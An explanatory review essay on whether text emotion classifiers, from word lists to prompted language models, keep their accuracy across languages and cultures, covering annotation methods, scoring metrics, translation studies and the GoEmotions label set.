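# How well text emotion classifiers work across cultures

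## What emotion classifiers do and what transfer means

A text emotion classifier is a program that labels the feeling in a piece of writing with a word such as "anger", a verdict such as "positive", or a number on a scale. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lists product reviews, well-being monitoring, mental health and hiring among the uses. Developers built most of these programs from English text and English emotion words, but people now run them on writing from around the world. Researchers disagree about how accurate the labels remain for writers from other cultures.

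In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave native speakers of several languages, at least five for each, a short scene in which relatives gather after months apart and the women of the family greet one another with cheek-to-cheek kisses. The text asks how you feel as you exchange the kisses. The majority answer was happiness among Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers and embarrassment among Chinese and Japanese speakers, so a classifier that gives the scene a single label can't match the majority in every language. The team kept only situations that language models had labeled differently in different languages, so the example shows that such texts exist but not how common they are.

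### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest kind uses a word list. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a widely used example, pairs thousands of English words with emotions such as joy, fear and anger. The program looks up each word of a post, counts the matches under each emotion and reports the totals. It does not use word order or context, so it counts "not happy" as happy unless somebody adds a rule for negation.

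A fine-tuned model starts as a general language model, trained on a very large body of text to represent words in context. Its developers then train it further on texts that people have labelled with emotions. SpanEmo, which is built on Google's BERT model, is a popular example. It can return only the labels in its training set, and its answers reflect the judgement of the people who labelled it.

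A prompted large language model classifies text by following a written instruction. Lecourt, Croitoru and Todorov (2025), in *Only ChatGPT gets me*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral" and told it to pick the one that a text arouses in most readers. Some users add worked examples to the instruction. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, included eight when they asked several models whether a text conveyed anger. One example, with the answer "yes", was a complaint about the lack of leg room behind Dad's seat. They also found that rewording the question changed the results considerably on English text, so a prompted model's score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

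Dorn and colleagues tested all three kinds on the same tweets, with GPT-4o-mini among the prompted models. They used the classifiers off the shelf, without retraining them on text from the people whose writing they would classify. Much of the evidence on culture concerns classifiers used this way.

Emotion classifiers differ in what they output as well as how they work. The coarsest output is polarity, or sentiment, which is positive, negative or neutral. Other classifiers choose among a few basic emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, or from a longer list such as the 27 emotion labels of GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments. Others give scores for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control).

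Coarse emotion labels can make two cultures look more alike than they are. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel if someone wore black to a wedding. The majority label was sadness in the United States, anger in Ethiopia and neutral in Germany. If the labels only record polarity (positive, negative or neutral), the American and Ethiopian answers are both negative, and only the German one differs. A polarity classifier may therefore seem to transfer well across cultures partly because it has fewer labels to confuse.

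The lists also don't match one another. When Dorn and colleagues merged more than forty labels from four schemes into seven, they had to deal with disgust being a basic emotion in one scheme and a type of anger in another.

### Two theories of what the labels name

The short list of basic emotions goes back to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), he held that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states, which evolved because each helped our ancestors with a recurring task such as facing danger or suffering a loss. In his account, each emotion is a family of related states that share a theme fixed by evolution and vary with learning and circumstance. He and a colleague had described more than 60 angry faces, for example, all with lowered brows and tightened lips. His evidence came mainly from faces. In an early study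 that Lecourt and colleagues describe, he told 189 adults and 130 children in New Guinea a story and asked them to choose the photograph that fitted it. The evidence for surprise was weaker than for the other emotions, since people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish it from fear. Ekman presented the 1992 article as more a research agenda than a theory, but *Universal Emotions*, a page by the organisation that carries his name, now lists seven emotions that it says everyone feels.

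For text, the theory predicts that the events that set off an emotion have something in common everywhere, and that "anger" names the same family of emotions in Hausa as in English. If so, a classifier moved to a new language would have to learn new words but not new categories. However, Ekman did not expect vocabulary to match the families neatly, because he thought many emotion words name variations within one family.

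The main rival is the theory of constructed emotion, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett set out in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016). According to *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, decades of brain imaging, facial coding and physiological measurement have produced no reliable fingerprint for any specific emotion, though that article also cites a dissenting analysis. Barrett argues that no such fingerprints exist. In her account, a person is always in a general state that is more or less pleasant and more or less activated, and the brain makes sense of that state with concepts from past experience and from other people. In an example from *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning*, someone who expects to meet a bear, and expects it to go badly, categorises the resulting feeling as fear. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* stresses that people use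 the concepts most relevant to their own culture.

If that is right, an English list of emotions is no more universal than a list from any other language. The nearest translation of "anger" may refer to a different range of feelings, and a classifier trained on American annotators' labels will reproduce American concepts. Pleasantness and activation may transfer better, since in this theory people construct emotions from them.

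The cheek-kissing scene is consistent with both theories. Ekman could say that Swahili and Japanese speakers appraise the greeting differently and then feel an emotion that both groups would recognise. Barrett could add that "embarrassment" and its Japanese counterpart may differ in meaning. To choose between the theories, we would have to know whether the labels mean the same thing, and we can't learn that by counting how often people choose each label. The counts are still relevant to the more practical question of whose answer a classifier should match.

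### How people make a test set

A test set is a collection of texts with labels that the testers treat as correct. The labels come from annotators, who read each text and record the emotion they see in it. Muhammad and colleagues gathered nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and recruited fluent speakers to mark every emotion that applied and rate its intensity from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators marked it and the average rating exceeded 0.5.

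Small choices in such a rule change the label. Suppose five annotators rate a post for anger and give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, so the post is labeled not angry. If one of the 1s were a 2, the average would be 0.6 and the post would be labeled angry, although three of the five annotators saw no anger. Belay and colleagues instead used the more familiar majority label, which is the answer that at least three of five annotators chose. They added two annotators if no answer had a majority. Under this rule, the post is not angry in either case.

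Belay and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting discards minority views. The loss is worse when annotators come from several cultures. If four Americans and one Ethiopian label the black dress at the wedding, the Ethiopian's answer will usually be discarded. One safeguard is to use ingroup annotators, who belong to the community whose writing they label. Dorn and colleagues did this for tweets with many features of African American English, and called the resulting labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a few annotators cannot represent a whole community.

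Annotators also need to know whose feeling they are judging. A football fan who gloats over a win is happy, but the losing side's supporters who read the post are not. Muhammad and colleagues asked for the perceived emotion, meaning what most people would think the speaker felt. Belay and colleagues asked annotators how they themselves would feel in a given situation, and the prompt in Lecourt and colleagues' test concerned the effect on readers. The labels in ISEAR, an older collection, came from the writers. According to Belay and colleagues, around 3,000 people in 37 countries reported events from their own lives that had caused a specific emotion. These labels measure different things, so a classifier that does well on one kind may do poorly on another even within one culture. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that annotation guidelines rarely state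 whose emotion to label.

Test makers have also rarely recorded cultural information. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024), a review of 154 publications, found that the field pays little attention to demographic and cultural differences and in effect assumes that everyone experiences emotions the same way.

Even people from one culture disagree about the emotion in a text, which limits what a classifier's score can mean. Muhammad and colleagues randomly split each text's annotations into two halves 1,000 times and checked whether both halves led to the same class. The halves generally matched more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers call that reliable, and for emotion it probably is, but a second panel of annotators might still have given many texts a different "correct" label.

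### Languages and cultures

Cross-lingual transfer means training a classifier on labelled text in one language and testing it on text in another. Cultural transfer means that the classifier's labels still match the judgement of people from the culture concerned, whatever the language. A classifier can achieve either without the other. It may process Japanese text well but assign the emotions an American would feel, or it may fail to transfer between two cultural groups who both write in English.

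Researchers often use label projection, in which they translate a labelled text and copy its emotion label onto the translation without asking any speaker of the second language. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, object that this treats emotion as unchanged by translation. If the "correct" Chinese label is a copy of the English one, a classifier that always gives the American answer gets a perfect score, and the test cannot detect any cultural difference. Belay and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, avoided this by translating their situations before anyone had labelled them and then asking native speakers for the labels.

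### What the scores measure

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, and 10 of them are angry. The classifier marks 20 posts as angry, and 6 of those really are.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the posts marked angry, how many were? | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Recall | Of the angry posts, how many did the classifier find? | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40 |
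| False positive rate | Of the posts that were not angry, how many did it mark angry? | 14/90 ≈ 0.16 |

Accuracy would make this classifier look better than it is. It labels 82 of 100 posts correctly, but a program that never answered "angry" would get 90 right. That program's F1 for anger would be zero, because its recall is zero. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A classifier with an F1 of 0.80 on joy and 0.40 on anger has a macro F1 of 0.60 over the two.

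F1 depends on how common the emotion is, which is a weakness when comparing countries. If the same classifier keeps its recall and false positive rate in a community where only 2 posts in 100 are angry, its precision still drops to about 0.07 and its F1 to about 0.13. The false positive rate does not depend on how common anger is, and it matters most to people whose calm posts are marked as angry.

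### Four causes of failure

When a score does fall in a new setting, the drop can have quite different causes, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes people in different cultures feel the same emotion but word it differently. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (2024) uses the linguist Raphael Micheli's distinction between emotion that a writer labels ("I am happy today"), displays through interjections and punctuation, or only suggests. Most annotation schemes have focused on labelled emotion, so classifiers built on them are likely to perform poorly where writers prefer to suggest it. Havaldar and colleagues note that Chinese has a direct translation of "I feel frustrated", but a Chinese speaker may choose another phrase in a situation where an American would say it. More annotated text from the community should help in these cases, and the emotion categories can stay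 the same.

In other cases, the same words or the same event carry a different emotion. Dorn and colleagues note that "You're a fool" may strike white Americans as an insult but is often banter among African Americans. Adding more text doesn't help if outsiders label it, because the classifier then learns the outsiders' reading more thoroughly. A sign of this problem is that ingroup and outgroup annotators disagree with each other about the same text more than ingroup annotators disagree among themselves.

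A label list can also lack the right word. Belay and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic no exact term for surprise. Muhammad and colleagues faced the converse problem in Algerian Arabic, and explained to annotators that a feeling such as bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. This failure is hard to see from the scores, because annotators can agree and the classifier can match them even when the list omits the category people would have chosen for themselves. To detect it, researchers have to let people answer in their own words.

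The last cause is that the text is of an unfamiliar kind or the language has little training data, which may have nothing to do with culture. Muhammad and colleagues took their Algerian Arabic sentences from a translated French novel, their Yoruba from the news and much of their English from personal stories on Reddit, because emotional text is hard to find in many languages. A gap between the Yoruba and English scores could therefore come from the genre, from the scarcity of Yoruba in the models' training, or from a real difference in how people express and judge feeling. One check is to test the classifier on English text of an equally unfamiliar kind. If its score drops as much, the change of genre may be enough to explain the gap.

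## The view that emotion labels carry across cultures

On the most optimistic view, people everywhere understand "anger" and "joy" similarly enough for English emotion categories to work in any language a classifier can read. A low score on text from another culture would then usually point to scarce training data or an unfamiliar kind of text, which developers could fix without changing the list of emotions. *XED* (2020), which presents a multilingual emotion dataset, briefly argues that affect categories are "quite universal", so a text should largely keep its emotion in translation.

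Supporters of this view need emotion words to overlap across cultures only enough for the job at hand, and many jobs don't require much overlap. For example, a company might want to know whether complaints got angrier after a price rise, using a classifier like the one in the worked example above, which finds 60 per cent of angry posts and wrongly marks about 16 per cent of the others. If real anger rises from 10 to 20 per cent of posts, the share marked angry rises from 20 to about 24 per cent. The company would underestimate the rise but correctly learn that anger went up. The same classifier can mislead when used to compare countries. If anger in a second country is still at 10 per cent, and the classifier finds 60 per cent of angry posts there but wrongly marks 25 per cent of the others, it will mark 28.5 per cent of posts as angry. That country will then appear angrier than the first,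 even though it has half the share of angry posts.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

The broadest evidence for a shared core of emotional meaning comes from vocabulary. Languages often use one word for two concepts, which linguists call colexification. English "funny" means both humorous and odd, and Russian *ruka* means both arm and hand. According to *From Text to Thought*, an article on language analysis in psychology, this often happens when speakers see the two concepts as similar. The number of languages that use one word for both concepts is therefore a rough measure of how similar the concepts are.

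*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) applied this idea to emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages. In a colexification network, each concept is a point, and a line joins two concepts when a language names both with the same word. The line is heavier when more languages do this. Researchers can build a network for each language family and check whether a concept such as "anger" has the same neighbours in all of them.

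Emotion labels often don't carry across cultures. Networks of related emotion concepts varied significantly between language families, and families that were geographically close had more similar networks, perhaps because neighbours borrow from each other. *Beyond English*, a review of psychological text analysis, gives the example of "anger". In English it is mainly related to wrath and rage, but in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus the concept is closer to envy, and in the Austronesian family, which includes Indonesian and Tagalog, it is more closely associated with pride.

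Despite this variation, Jackson and colleagues found that every language family separated emotions primarily by valence and physiological activation. Later studies of the same kind of network are broadly consistent with this finding. In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that the four emotion concepts with the most connections to others were good, want, bad and love. Good and bad are little more than names for pleasant and unpleasant. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, also connected the networks to the emotional meaning of words.

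This is good evidence for a shared but coarse core. Valence separates joy from sadness, and activation separates sadness from anger. Neither does much to separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and activated. The finding therefore supports polarity labels more strongly than basic emotion labels, and it doesn't favour Ekman's theory over Barrett's, since it fits both.

Closer comparisons of single words support the view less. *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2013 study in which Kayyal and Russell tested English emotion words against their Arabic translations. Only one pair, "happiness" and *farah*, passed the tests of equivalence. A supporter can fairly reply that a classifier doesn't need full equivalence, because two words can differ slightly in meaning and still lead speakers of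 both languages to give most posts the same label. Checking whether they do requires looking at texts rather than dictionaries.

### GPT models in twelve languages

The best-known test on texts is in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo almost 48,000 tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages. These OpenAI models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the test's design is still useful. The prompts were simple and contained no examples. For emotions, the model had to choose from a list the emotion that best represented the writer's mental state. Human annotators who had read the original texts supplied the correct labels, so the test isn't circular, as it would be with copied labels.

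The table compares the best of the three GPT models with the best classifier from the study that produced each dataset. Those classifiers, unlike the GPT models, were trained on labelled text.

| Task | Language | Best GPT model (F1) | Best trained classifier (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | English | 0.685 | 0.677 |
| Emotions | English | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Emotions | Indonesian | 0.785 | 0.795 |
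| Offensiveness | Turkish | 0.762 | 0.826 |
| Polarity | Amharic | 0.646 | 0.640 |
| Polarity | Hausa | 0.682 | 0.826 |
| Polarity | Tsonga | 0.448 | 0.607 |

The Indonesian result supports this view most strongly. Indonesian belongs to the language family in which anger is associated with pride, yet GPT-4 Turbo matched Indonesian annotators about as well as English-speaking ones. However, the two tests used different lists of emotions. The English list included optimism, and the Indonesian list had fear and love instead. The study covered twelve languages but tested discrete emotions only in these two. The tests in Arabic and the eight African languages used only polarity labels, and the Turkish test was about offensiveness.

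Results in the eight African languages also suggest that emotion labels carry across cultures. Average F1 rose from 0.455 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.520 with GPT-4 and 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo. In Amharic it rose from 0.226 to 0.646. The annotators' labels stayed the same, so if the early failures had come from a deep difference in how Amharic speakers judge feeling, a newer general-purpose model would be unlikely to do so much better. Poor command of the language is a likelier cause. However, GPT-4 Turbo may have seen some of the African tweets in training, because its training data ran to December 2023 and the tweets come from a 2023 publication.

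Rathje and colleagues also checked whether the language of the instructions mattered. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompt into Indonesian, and the model gave nearly the same answers. Word lists did badly even in English. On 213 headlines that people had rated from 1 to 7, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.59 to 0.77, depending on the emotion, while the word lists' scores correlated at 0.22 to 0.30. The researchers concluded that GPT could help social science move beyond its reliance on Western samples. They noted that they had no detailed demographic data on the annotators, and so could hardly examine whose judgements the models matched.

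The closest recent counterpart is *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* by Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026). In autumn 2026 they tested several systems, including GPT-6 Luna, on four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear) in ten social-media datasets. Without training on labelled examples, GPT-6 Luna reached an average macro F1 of 0.71. A smaller model fine-tuned on one dataset at a time scored 0.72 when tested on the same dataset, but averaged only 0.55 when tested on a different one.

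For the question of culture, the spread of GPT-6 Luna's scores is more interesting than the average:

| Language | Datasets | Macro F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| German | 2 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Italian | 2 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| French | 1 | 0.53 |

German has both the best score, on Reddit posts, and the worst, on Facebook posts. Fear is so rare in the Facebook posts that only one or two texts in the test set express it, so a single mistake can sharply lower the average. Within these languages, the source of the texts and the way annotators labelled them matter more than the language, as the optimistic view predicts. But all five languages are European, and the researchers removed more than 5,000 texts with more than one of the four emotions, which are probably the ones people would disagree about. The study can't show how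 well a current model works in Hausa or Tsonga.

Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, applied a single list of 11 emotions to 23 languages, including Swahili, Tamil and Japanese. A program generated 50,000 training texts for each language. The largest model scored a micro F1 (which pools all the labels) of 0.87 on synthetic texts of the same kind. On human-labelled English, Arabic and Spanish texts, it ranked emotions about as well as specialist English models did. For the other 20 languages, the 0.87 is mostly evidence that the model learned how the generator uses the labels, which may differ from how Tamil speakers, for example, use them. Piccolo and colleagues tested a public model from the same company, also trained on synthetic text in 23 languages. On eight of their datasets it scored 0.50, against 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna.

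### Does a translation keep the emotion?

If emotion labels carry across cultures, they should still apply after a text is translated. This matters because, for many languages, label projection from English is the only affordable way to get training data. Researchers disagree widely about whether it works.

In *Emotion Preservation in Translation*, a pilot study from 2020, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues started with 6,427 lines from English-language film subtitles, mostly from American films of the 1970s and 1980s, which annotators had each labelled with one of eight emotions. For each of Finnish, French and Italian, two native or near-native speakers who had not worked on the English lines then labelled the translations. The label stayed the same for 86 per cent of lines in Finnish, 83 per cent in French and 82 per cent in Italian. Joy and sadness mostly carried over well, while surprise carried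 over least often, at 70 to 74 per cent.

Kajava and colleagues report that the two Finnish annotators matched the English labels on 88 and nearly 90 per cent of lines, but that agreement between annotators was only 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Two people who match the English labels that often must agree with each other on at least about 77 per cent of lines, which implies a kappa above 0.7 when there are eight roughly equally common labels. The researchers notice the mismatch and suggest that uneven label frequencies might be responsible, but the frequencies are not uneven enough. A possible explanation is that lines an annotator skipped counted in one figure and not in the other. If so, the percentages are too high, because people would tend to skip the lines whose emotion had become unclear.

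Two other studies are often cited for this view, and Belay and colleagues cite both. They cite Tahir and colleagues (2023) for the finding that labels change mostly because annotation is difficult, not because languages differ. The other study is *XLM-EMO* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022), which trained one model on four emotions in 19 languages and reached an average macro F1 of 0.86. That score tells us little about French, German or Hindi readers, because Bianchi and colleagues made their French and German data by translating Spanish tweets with DeepL and keeping the Spanish labels, and their Hindi data was also translated. On three human-labelled datasets from outside its training collection, the model scored between 0.62 and 0.73.

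Qian and colleagues found much heavier losses. They took about 5,500 emotional posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, translated them into English with the May 2022 version of Google Translate, and asked two qualified translators to mark every error that affected the emotion. (Belay and colleagues mistakenly describe the direction as English to Chinese.) About half of the translations had at least one such error. A post meaning "I'm in a very bad mood" became "I'm in a good mood". Another, in which a player boasted of being too good to have rivals, became a complaint about having no friends.

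Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Kajava's annotators saw only the translated line and chose a label, so a slight loss of intensity left the result unchanged. Qian's translators compared the two versions and recorded even slight changes as errors. If we ignore the errors they called minor, 58 per cent of the posts kept their emotion, which is still far below 82 to 86 per cent. The two translators agreed only modestly on how serious an error was (a kappa of 0.37), so the boundary between minor and major errors is uncertain.

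The texts were also very different. Film subtitles are usually short and in fairly standard language, and Kajava's team had removed lines that seemed ambiguous or neutral. Weibo users write in slang, some of which swaps characters for others that sound or look alike to get past censors. The most frequent words in the faulty translations were swear words and emphatic adverbs, which carry the feeling. Earlier studies that Qian's team review fit this pattern. One found that a sentiment tool did about equally well on German, Russian and Spanish news before and after machine translation, but work on Arabic and English social media traced changes in sentiment to sarcasm, metaphor and ambiguous words.

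Evidence is mixed on whether language distance explains how well emotion labels carry over in translation. The labels carried over better to Finnish, which is unrelated to English, than to French or Italian. But some features of Chinese caused trouble. Writers often leave out the subject, so "Will you die if you pull me up?", said in anger, became "Can I die if I pull", which sounds more like fear. Chinese also lacks a grammatical marker for hypothetical conditions and puts no spaces between words. A good translator can handle all of this, so distance may matter mainly because it makes poor translation more likely.

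Translation quality probably accounts for a good deal. Nobody knows who translated the subtitles, and the sources may include professionals, amateurs and people correcting machine output. The Weibo translations were done by machine, with no human correction. Troiano, Klinger and Padó (2020), in *Lost in Back-Translation*, offer the clearest evidence that machine translation can lose emotion. They translated texts into another language and back again, and some of the emotion disappeared. Because the texts ended up in their original language, the loss didn't come from a second culture judging them. The system could produce translations that kept the right emotion but had ranked others higher, and using an emotion classifier to choose among its candidates recovered almost all of the loss.

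No study in this dispute varied the language while holding the kind of text and the translator's skill constant, so we can't say how much each factor contributes. The evidence suggests that copying labels to translated text is tolerable when the text is plain and the translation is competent, but risky for slang.

### Broad meaning and particular texts

Even with perfect translations, people who hold this view would have to accept that speakers of two languages can agree on what anger is and still disagree about whether a given sentence expresses it. For example, the English label for the subtitle "There are a hundred other places that really need the water!" was anger, but both Italian annotators chose sadness. Kajava and colleagues attribute this to the general overlap between emotions rather than to anything specifically Italian, and they accept that no label is universally correct for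 a single sentence.

Such cases may matter little to somebody tracking the mood of thousands of posts, but they matter a great deal to a person whose single message a program has flagged. They also become more common when the text describes an event whose meaning depends on local custom. Belay and colleagues picked 400 situations likely to bring out cultural differences, and the majority labels of any two countries matched on only 29 to 55 per cent of them.

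## The view that finer categories fix the problem

The majority label for a situation can differ between two countries because people there feel differently about it, or because the list of labels lacks the word they wanted and each group chose a different substitute. Ekman's six basic emotions include one clearly pleasant feeling, joy, and no word for shame, gratitude or longing. A classifier limited to them has to label a thank-you note as joy and an apology as whichever emotion seems nearest. If much of the apparent mismatch between cultures comes from such forced choices, a longer and better-chosen list should reduce it.

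The best-known attempt at such a list is GoEmotions, a dataset built mainly at Google. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, published its 27 labels together with a rule for folding them into Ekman's six. The rule shows how much the short list discards:

| Basic emotion | GoEmotions labels that fold into it |
|---|---|
| Joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
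| Sadness | sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse |
| Surprise | surprise, confusion, curiosity, realization |
| Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval |
| Fear | fear, nervousness |
| Disgust | disgust |

With coarse categories, a classifier labels an apology, a bereavement and an awkward moment at a party all as sadness. It would give the same label to the answers of the Chinese and Japanese speakers who found the cheek-to-cheek greeting embarrassing. A company that sees only "joy" can't tell whether customers are thanking it or laughing at it.

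Supporters can also point to psychology studies, cited by Demszky and colleagues, that distinguished 27 kinds of emotion in people's responses to short videos and 28 in facial expressions. A longer list also preserves information, since a researcher can merge gratitude into joy later but can't recover gratitude from a text marked only "joy".

### How the team chose the labels

The team began with emotions that the video research had identified and made sure that Ekman's six were among them. Raters labelled 3,000 comments in a first pilot, where they could add emotions missing from the list, and 2,000 more in a second. According to a Google blog post also titled *GoEmotions* (Alon and Ko, 2021), the team considered 56 candidates in all. It dropped emotions that raters seldom chose, confused with others or couldn't detect in text, including boredom, doubt, indifference and calmness. It added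 six that raters suggested or that often appeared in the comments, among them pride, relief and remorse. The final list has 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous emotions, plus "neutral".

The 58,009 comments are in English and date from 2005 to January 2019. Each is 3 to 30 words long, counting punctuation marks. The team removed the most offensive material and used a preliminary classifier to keep common emotions from crowding out rare ones. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. The raters marked the emotions they thought the writer had expressed, and chose "neutral" if unsure. They did not see who wrote the comment, which forum it came from or what it replied to. The most commonly used version of the dataset keeps a label only if at least two raters chose it.

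All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and some labeled far more comments than others. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports an average of about 2,400 comments per rater, with a standard deviation nearly as large, so the habits of a few busy raters may have shaped many of the labels.

Demszky and colleagues justify their choice of raters in a footnote, citing a 2019 study which found that the emotion judgements of Indian and American English speakers largely occupy the same dimensions. However, that study was about tone of voice, which is a weak guide to how people read written slang. People whose judgements share the same dimensions can also disagree about a particular text, such as whether "hell yeah my brother" expresses annoyance or excitement. The team did list the raters' nationality and Reddit's user base, which leans towards young men, among the likely sources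 of bias, and it left the cross-cultural robustness of the ratings to future work.

### Are the 27 labels really distinct?

Two labels are worth keeping separate only if different people distinguish them in roughly the same way. Demszky and colleagues tested this with principal preserved component analysis, a method used in earlier research on speech. They randomly split each comment's ratings in half and averaged each half. This gave two tables, X and Y, with a row for each comment and a column for each emotion.

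Ordinary principal component analysis finds the combinations of columns that vary most within one table, so it can pick up a single rater's quirks. The "preserved" version finds combinations that vary together in both tables, X and Y, by calculating the eigenvectors of XᵀY + YᵀX, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. A quirk in one table rarely has a match in the other, so it contributes little.

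Suppose, for example, that the list has only two labels, joy and excitement. Let *a* be how strongly a label's ratings in one half vary with its ratings in the other, and assume *a* is the same for both labels. Let *b* be how strongly joy ratings in one half vary with excitement ratings in the other. The analysis returns two components, "joy plus excitement", with a strength proportional to *a* + *b*, and "joy minus excitement", with a strength proportional to *a* − *b*. If raters used the words interchangeably, *a* would equal *b* and the second component would disappear, leaving in effect one label. The second component remains if raters agree even slightly on which comments are excited rather than merely joyful.

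With 27 labels there can be at most 27 components. To test them, the team left out one rater at a time and ran the analysis on the other raters' judgements of the same comments. It then checked whether the left-out rater's judgements correlated with the others' along each component, after controlling for stronger components. The correlation was reliably above zero for all 27 (p < 0.0000015). In the earlier speech research, only 12 of 30 components had passed.

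The result is good evidence that no label merely duplicates the others. But each component is a blend of labels, so Alon and Ko overstate the result when they conclude that each emotion captures a unique part of the data. The test checks only whether agreement is above zero, so weak agreement is enough to pass. The pilots had already removed emotions that raters confused. And because every rater came from India, the test can't show whether Americans or Kenyans would distinguish emotions in the same way.

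### How well classifiers use the longer list

Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on most of the comments and tested it on the rest. Its macro F1 was 0.46 on the full list, 0.64 on the six groups plus neutral and 0.69 on four sentiment classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). Scores varied widely between emotions. Gratitude scored 0.86, relief 0.15 and grief 0. Remorse scored 0.66, higher than the 0.59 for the broader sadness group that includes it. The model did best on emotions with giveaway words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement, so it may not do as well with writers who express the same feelings indirectly.

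Later systems have improved on this modestly. For *Emo Pillars*, Shvets (2025) gave the language model Mistral-7B plot summaries of films, books and television series from English Wikipedia, and had it write lines the characters might say for each of the 28 emotion categories. Shvets then trained smaller models on 300,000 of these lines. The best one scored 0.55 on GoEmotions after further training on GoEmotions itself, but only 0.28 without it, even though the labels had the same names and definitions.

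In the 2025 test by Lecourt and colleagues, prompted models did worse than a fine-tuned BERT. GPT-4o scored 0.31 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.29, against about 0.52 for BERT. The comparison is imperfect because the original prompt asked which emotion a text arouses in readers, while the GoEmotions raters had judged what the writer expressed. Also, part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's improvement from 0.23 to 0.29 came from prompts that told it how many emotions the raters had chosen, which nobody would know in practice. Both GPT models are also old. The autumn 2026 test of GPT-6 Luna by Piccolo and colleagues covered only four emotions, so it doesn't show how a current model would handle 28.

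Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, trained small classifiers on the output of twelve recent text encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They left the encoders themselves unchanged. The best combination reached 0.60 on the six groups plus neutral, below the 0.64 of the 2020 BERT.

| Classifier | Training on GoEmotions | Categories | Macro F1 |
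|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2020 | whole model | 28 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, tested in 2025 | none | 28 | 0.31 |
| Emo Pillars, 2025 | none | 28 | 0.28 |
| Emo Pillars, 2025 | whole model | 28 | 0.55 |
| BERT, 2020 | whole model | 7 | 0.64 |
| Gemini Embedding 001, tested in 2026 | small classifier on top | 7 | 0.60 |

In these tests, training on GoEmotions mattered more than the age of the model, probably because part of the task is learning how its raters used the emotion words. If so, off-the-shelf models would be less reliable in other communities, which may use those words differently.

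The best evidence for the finer list comes from ISEAR, the collection of events that people reported from their own lives, because its seven emotions include shame and guilt. A classifier limited to Ekman's six has no label for either and would score zero on both, so its macro F1 could not exceed 5/7, or about 0.71, even if it made no mistakes on the other five. Shvets counted "embarrassment" as shame and "remorse" as guilt. The model scored 0.61 with no training on ISEAR and 0.75 after training on it, and the second score is above that limit.

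### Pleasant and unpleasant inside small language models

A model's answers don't show whether it lacks a distinction or merely fails to name it. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani tried to separate the two in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (November 2026). They asked seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to identify the emotion in 36,308 GoEmotions comments that each had a single label. The models have roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team recorded each model's internal representation of the prompt at the last position before it answered. A clustering program then grouped the comments by how close their representations were, without using the labels.

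In all seven models, the comments divided most cleanly into two groups, one mostly pleasant and the other mostly unpleasant. Treating these groups as positive and negative gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for positive and negative comments) of 78 to 84 per cent. Clusters also tended to mix related emotions, such as fear with nervousness and grief with sadness. The models' answers could be equally coarse. The smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State" for "Btw–I love your flair!", which the raters had labelled love.

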